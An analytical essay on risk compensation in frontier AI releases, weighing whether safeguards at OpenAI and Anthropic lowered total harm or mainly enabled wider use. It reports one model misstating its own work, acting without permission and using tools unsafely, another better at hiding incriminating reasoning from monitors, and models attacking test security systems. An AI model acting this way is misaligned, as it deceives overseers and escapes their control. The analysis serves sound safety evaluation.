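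OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the accident, but on August 7 the company said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI delayed the release to do more testing and paused internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements. On September 1 it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

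OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this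 might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence of restraint in these cases, because the company gave up a nearly finished product after its own alignment tests. But it gave up only an improvement to its best product, GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month and was still on sale. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had also launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only the week before the cancellation.

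OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes a combination of alignment, isolated environments, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous actions, and says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. If GPT-6.2 passed because OpenAI had learned to align such models better, a safety gain led to a release. But training runs vary, and GPT-6.1 may have been the result of a bad run. In that case, a second attempt could have passed with much the same methods.

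When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, it said it would concentrate on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. A developer in Trammell's model also applies a safety gain to more capable systems. OpenAI also criticised GPT-6.1 for being worse than its predecessor. If each new model only has to be as well behaved as the last, the chance of misbehavior in a given task won't rise from one model to the next, but the damage from each failure and the number of tasks still could.

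### The missing comparison

Developers now show restraint in at least some cases, so they could respond to better safeguards by relaxing it. To know whether a safeguard raised or lowered total risk, we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had never had the safeguard. Seat-belt researchers could use states without a law for comparison, but we can't observe what would have followed if Anthropic had built Fable 5 without classifiers.

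A simple example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a year of public access to a model without safeguards would cause 100 units of expected harm, and the safeguards prevent 95 percent of it. The company releases the model with the safeguards at the start of the year, so the expected harm is 5. The table compares this with three things it might have done if it had not had the safeguards:

| Without the safeguards, the company would have | Expected harm without them | Expected harm with them | Change | Compensation share |
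|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the model from the public all year | 0 | 5 | +5 | Undefined |
| Released it after nine months | 25 | 5 | −20 | 16% |
| Released it at once | 100 | 5 | −95 | 0% |

In the first row, the safeguards increase harm because they are the only reason the public has the model. The compensation share is undefined there, because without the safeguards there would have been no public use, and so no public risk to reduce. For a model that a company would otherwise have withheld completely, the change in harm is a better measure.

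If it is uncertain what the company would do without the safeguards, they reduce expected harm as long as the chance of an immediate release without them is greater than the fraction of harm they fail to prevent. That threshold is 5 percent for these safeguards but 50 percent for safeguards that prevent only half the harm, so the dangerous valley is a bigger worry with the weaker ones.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for about two months, and it still didn't offer Mythos 5 to the public after Fable 5 came out. Both facts suggest that it would not have released an unprotected model in June. They are much weaker evidence of what it would have done by December, or of whether it would have used cruder safeguards instead, such as refusing every question about software security. A model with those safeguards might have been nearly as safe and much less popular.

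It is even harder to tell what OpenAI would have done with Astra if the new safeguards had failed, because OpenAI decides for itself when a risk is "sufficiently" small. A company that badly wants to release a model may accept weaker evidence when stronger evidence isn't available. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 shows that OpenAI doesn't always do this, but it doesn't show that the company would have held Astra back for long.

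### Rivals, prices and computing power

Competition makes it less likely that a company would have waited indefinitely. If competitors were going to match Mythos Preview within seven months, for example, continuing to restrict it would have protected the public only until they did. OpenAI released Astra less than three months after Fable 5.

Rivals also affect how much harm a release adds. If an attacker can switch to another company's model, withholding Fable 5 prevents less harm than attackers cause with it. For example, Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report showed that several weaker models could do the same things.

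The companies seem to think it is hard to slow down alone. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes collective action among the leading developers and government measures that "shift incentives". These proposals would make little sense if each company could easily slow down by itself, although they could also help a company explain why it hasn't.

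Use can grow for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Earlier in June, before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. These organisations used a model without the public safeguards, so Fable's classifiers can't explain the expansion. Anthropic may have expanded the project because it had more confidence in the partners, or because of demand.

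Prices fell at the same time, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 costing less than half as much as Mythos Preview. With a demand elasticity of 1, halving the price would double use even if nothing else had changed. The new models were also more capable. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to finish a change across a very large codebase that would have taken a team over two months. Customers have good reason to use a more capable model more, whether or not it is safer.

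Limited computing power also held use back for a time. Anthropic expected more demand than it could easily serve, so it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until June 22 and charge extra after that. A safety gain can't add much use while a developer is short of computing power. Some Fable 5 users would otherwise have used Opus 4.8, so their use changes total risk only by the difference in risk between the two models.

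Safeguards can even reduce use. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of internal research adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it watches. If monitoring customers' work raised prices by 20 percent, use would fall by about 17 percent, assuming a demand elasticity of 1. False alarms also reduce use by interrupting legitimate work. Astra's monitoring can pause a task until the user reviews it, or stop the task altogether if a developer is running the model through their own or another company's software.

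### Whether risk per use fell by more than use grew

OpenAI published several comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which monitors flagged serious misaligned behavior about half as often for Astra as for Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead.

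| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Growth in use that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak requests the model did not refuse | 41% | 8.5% | To 4.8 times the old level |
| Flags for serious misaligned behavior | Baseline | About half | To about twice the old level |
| Tests in which the model attacked surrounding systems | 56% | 0% | None found in this test |

The last column assumes that each failure does the same damage as before, which is unlikely. OpenAI rates Astra much better than Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws. If each successful jailbreak did three times as much damage, attempts would have to grow by only about 61 percent to cancel the improvement in refusals.

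Attackers can also try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 99.5 percent of the time with Sol and 59 percent of the time with Astra. That is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than for a single attempt. However, the refusal figures don't include the effect of OpenAI's other safeguards, including stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky, which could stop a persistent attacker.

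The fall in misalignment flags may partly reflect monitors missing more of Astra's misbehavior. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. If, for example, monitors caught 90 percent of Sol's violations but only 60 percent of Astra's, the true number would have fallen by a quarter instead of a half. The gap in detection could be much smaller in ordinary work, because OpenAI saw Astra evade its monitors mainly when researchers had instructed it to. The test with the surrounding security systems is less exposed to this problem because it measured what the models tried to do, but it ran without production safeguards and doesn't describe normal use.

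Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic's automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, about as low as in Opus 4.8. Because the newer model is more capable, total risk from misalignment could rise even if use stayed the same. The new classifiers mainly protect against misuse and would not remove that increase.

These results make it plausible that the risk of some kinds of misuse fell substantially. They don't establish that total risk fell, because the companies' tests don't measure how much the safeguards increased use or how much harm each failure caused.

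### What an estimate would need

A usable estimate of the compensation share would need the same measure of harm for old and new systems, such as serious incidents per million hours of agent work, weighted by damage. Companies would also need to publish how much people used each model, separating the general public from vetted partners and simple questions from long tasks with access to important systems. Weekly user counts would miss most of the added risk when a customer goes from asking for advice to letting an agent run for hours.

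The developer's alternative plan is the hardest part to observe. Before testing a safeguard, a company could record which model it would release, when and to whom, both if the safeguard worked and if it failed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If those documents included the alternative plan, an outside auditor could later compare it with what the company did. The record would be more credible if someone other than the developer kept it, since a company might otherwise write down whatever plan made its safeguards look best.

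Experiments could measure part of how users respond to better safeguards. When Anthropic has a more accurate biology classifier, it could introduce the classifier first for randomly chosen groups of approved researchers, then compare how much they and the other approved researchers use the model and what they use it for. This would help separate the classifier's effect from that of falling prices and new capabilities, which would affect all the groups equally. It would not measure how the classifier changed Anthropic's decision to release the model.

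The suspension of Fable 5 gives researchers only a weak additional comparison, even though everyone lost access on the same day for reasons unrelated to most users' behavior. The public had used the model for only three days beforehand, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Serious cyberattacks take time to plan and discover, so an effect on their number would be hard to detect.

The launch documents for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra do not give a compensation share. Gan's figures of 26 to 34 percent for competing developers come from a model built on forecasters' judgments, and a few releases by two companies are not enough to check them. A company's own staff could learn more by reviewing past decisions and asking which models it would have held back without the better safeguards, but their answers would depend on memory and on what they now want to believe.
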